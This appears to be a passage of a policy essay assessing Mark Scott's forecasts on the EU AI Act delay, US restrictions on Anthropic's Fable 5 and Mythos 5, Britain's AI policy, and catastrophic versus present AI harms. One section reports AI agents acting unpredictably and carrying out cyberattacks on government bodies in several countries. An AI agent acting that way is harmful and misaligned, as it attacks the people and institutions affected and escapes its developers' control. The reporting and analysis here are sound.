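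His best forecast was about the Digital Omnibus. In early November 2025, there were rumors in Brussels that the Commission would shelve parts of the AI Act. In *Europe's 'Jekyll and Hyde' tech strategy* (2025), Scott instead predicted a slower rollout. The Commission proposed one on November 19, according to *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025). The changes took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), companies whose software helps with hiring or credit scoring now have until December 2027 to comply. Makers of products with AI built in, such as toys and lifts, have until August 2028.

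High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so some systems that companies launch during the 16-month delay may never have to comply. The EU also freed AI in machinery from many of the act's direct requirements, which is close to the shelving that Scott had thought unlikely.

Other changes went the opposite way. The EU banned "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of people without their consent, and made the Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcing the rules on more systems. The act's enforcement provisions and most of its transparency rules applied from August 2 as planned. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026) left all this out when it described postponement as the regulation's "only real purpose".

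Scott thought the delay would do little for growth. He argued that the strictest parts of the act affected few European companies, and that the real obstacle was the EU's failure to create a working single market for digital businesses. He complained that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report prompted the changes, had blamed regulation "without much evidence". Scott gave no figures for his own explanation either, and Draghi had also blamed the unfinished single market in his report. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) objected more specifically that most of the act's problems lie in its design, so moving the deadline will not solve them.

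### "This fixation on AI is a mistake"

Scott had earlier just described governments' priorities, but by October 2025 he was telling governments that those priorities were wrong. He made this criticism in *Looking beyond the AI hype*, the edition that introduced his data access report.

Scott argued that AI had become the only priority for governments, companies, charities and campaigners. He wrote that the US government had cut its funding for digital policy and that many foundations were moving from social media to AI. Yet social media platforms had more influence over people's lives than ever, and European regulation of them had been "more bark than bite". He argued that better regulation would need better evidence, which outsiders could start to gather at fairly low cost. He considered the rush to AI a mistake because it took limited money and attention away from social media, a problem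 that he called "equally pressing" and that funders could act on immediately.

Scott mentioned existential risk only near the end of the piece. In both the newsletter and the Tech Policy Press version, he contrasted the "near-and-present harms" of social media with "the alarmism" that AI might some day threaten humanity's existence. He did not explain why he thought the threat was exaggerated.

The point about funding is plausible, although he gave no totals. The remark about alarmism fits poorly with his earlier reporting from Paris, where long-term fears had "given way" to the pursuit of growth. If so, fear of extinction had not pushed social media aside. Governments were focused on data centers and investment, which drew attention away from people who worried about extinction as well as people who studied platforms.

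Scott has voiced alarm about AI's harm to public debate. During the 2024 elections he asked readers to calm down about AI, but in *What will happen in tech policy during 2026?* (2026) he told them it was "time to freak out". He still doubted that AI would decide any election, but he feared that cheap, convincing fakes would lead some voters to question everything they saw. He cited a report by the advocacy group Reset Tech that found more than 150 YouTube channels attacking Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, with AI-made fakes. The channels produced about 56,000 videos in 2025, with almost 1.2 billion views in total.

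That is an average of about 21,000 views a video, and it does not show whether anyone became less trusting. By May 2026 Scott considered the use of AI to profile voters a greater challenge to the American midterms than deepfakes. There was nothing wrong with his warning people before the evidence was complete, but he had not accepted such warnings from people worried about existential risk.

### Corrections in June 2026

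Three of the five mistakes that Scott listed in the hundredth edition, *What I got wrong*, bear on AI policy.

Scott had predicted a "digital Cold War" in which Washington would tighten export controls on China and other countries would have to choose how far to go along. Instead, he wrote, Washington let Nvidia ship some of its advanced chips to China, though American bureaucracy and Chinese reluctance to rely on them held up the trade. The two governments discussed cooperating on AI governance when Trump visited Beijing in May. On May 30 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised the state of relations, and a day later the Commerce Department closed a possible loophole for selling high-end technology to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Scott called this "managed incoherence" and thought it harder for Middle Powers to deal with than open hostility. The description fits these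 events, but it is broad enough to fit almost anything Washington might have done next.

Because Scott had focused on Western capitals, he had missed a growing body of AI rules elsewhere. Brazil was considering a law much like the EU's, with risk assessments and several regulators, but had not enacted it. Japan had chosen public research funding and voluntary guidelines. Its regulators could request information and publicly shame companies but could not fine them. Singapore had published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and wanted to set standards that other countries would use.

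Scott conceded that critics could describe much of this as voluntary guidance. South Korea would have been a better example, since its AI law took effect in January 2026 and allows for fines. He was also too hard on himself, since he had praised Japan's approach at length and compared South Korea's proposals to the EU's in *A game plan for middle powers*.

A month later, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The meeting supports his view that a purely Western account is inadequate, but it also shows why rules outside the West may have limited force. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing power and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Brazil, for example, can regulate how companies use a model within its borders but has little influence over how an American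 laboratory builds one.

The third correction was about Britain. In *Postcard from London* (2025), Scott had proposed that Britain enforce its new online safety and competition laws well enough for other countries to copy them. He also suggested that it let companies test new products under its regulators' supervision, put more public and pension money into British technology, and resist pressure from Washington to weaken its rules. He doubted that the country's AI Safety Institute could achieve much despite its excellent staff, because it had few powers and depended on its American counterpart to get the biggest companies to cooperate. By June 2026, he wrote, Britain was "an also-ran" and none of his proposals had been taken up.

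The available record of Scott's writing ends with this edition, in early June 2026. It contains no response to the American export controls later that month, the incidents involving AI agents or the policies of Britain's new government.

### Washington switches off a model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful generally available model. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

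The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) notes that only days earlier the administration had promised in an executive order not to impose controls of this kind. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". This was the government's second clash with Anthropic in four months. In the first, it told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems because the company had refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses.

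This supports Scott's correction about American incoherence. The order treated a British engineer and a Chinese one alike, which would make no sense in a Cold War fought with allies. It fits much less well with his January forecast that Washington would press other countries to accept an American approach of "no regulation". A government that can make a company withdraw its best product within hours is regulating, even if it has no settled rules for doing so. In May 2025 Scott had at least named national security as one of the things replacing the drive to regulate. He did not foresee that it could lead to a tougher restriction than any the AI Act had produced by then.

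The Atlantic Council, where Scott is a fellow, warned in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) that until Congress passes legislation, American developers can lose their flagship products with little notice.

### AI agents and Britain's change of course

In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026), Breese described growing reports that AI agents from American laboratories had acted unpredictably and carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. These incidents are hard to place in Scott's division between present harms and existential worries, because they were present harms and also small examples of what people fear from more capable systems. That fear is of software that pursues a task in ways its makers did not intend and cannot reliably prevent.

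They also revealed a gap in the law. James Arnott, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Breese that an AI agent apparently cannot be liable for fraud in Britain. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said the developers and deployers had to bear responsibility because only they could have changed the outcome.

By then, Britain was more ambitious than Scott had found it in June. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, appointed an AI minister and set up an AI taskforce. He said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to put AI "center stage" in 2027 and then develop a global code. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported his warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it.

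British law on AI has changed less than the government's speeches about it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, because it lacked the necessary data centers and its copyright law prevented companies from training such models. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, and no British law specifically targets the most advanced models. Narayan also wants Britain to develop such models itself. Scott's complaint that it is hard to say what London stands for on technology still applies, but "inertia" no longer describes a government trying to lead on AI safety.

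### Catastrophe or present harm

People who want governments to put catastrophic risk first point out that nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone, whereas societies can make bad rules for social media, see the results and try again. Even a small probability of extinction matters a great deal, they argue, since a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

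Regulation is also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main high-risk duties will apply more than six years later. The EU's competition case against Google took 14 years. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI 'could kill us all' within the next decade* (2026) reported warnings from several Anthropic developers, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company, spoke of the end of this decade. If their dates are even roughly right, a government that waits for conclusive evidence will have no time left to legislate.

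The weak point in the calculation is the probability, which nobody can measure. A high enough number would justify almost any policy. Anthropic's developers know the systems well, but their forecasts are still judgments. The agent incidents show that laboratories do not fully control their products, but they fall far short of showing that those products could kill everyone. Still, this uncertainty is a reason to investigate, and "alarmism" is a poor description of a concern shared by people who build the technology.

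The obvious argument for Scott's emphasis is that present harms already have victims. Breese mentions a false AI-produced intelligence report that could have led to war, and evidence linking AI use to poor mental health, though the link does not prove that AI was the cause. Outside pressure can also get results. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Meta recently agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers.

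Scott could have made a better argument in *Looking beyond the AI hype*, which is that governments need practice at regulating technology companies. A regulator that struggles to obtain public posts from Meta is unlikely to learn the truth about an AI laboratory's unreleased model. Enforcing platform rules trains inspectors, produces court rulings on what companies must disclose and teaches officials which audits are worthless. Voters can also check whether politicians have enforced those rules, whereas a minister can claim to have banned superintelligence without changing any law.

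This is a good reason to pay for platform research, and most of the recommendations in Scott's data access report are cheap enough to fund without taking money from AI safety. Legislators' time is scarcer than funding, so they should prioritize rules for the most advanced AI now. They can pass a better social media law in five years if the current one fails, but they may not get a second attempt at the AI rules.
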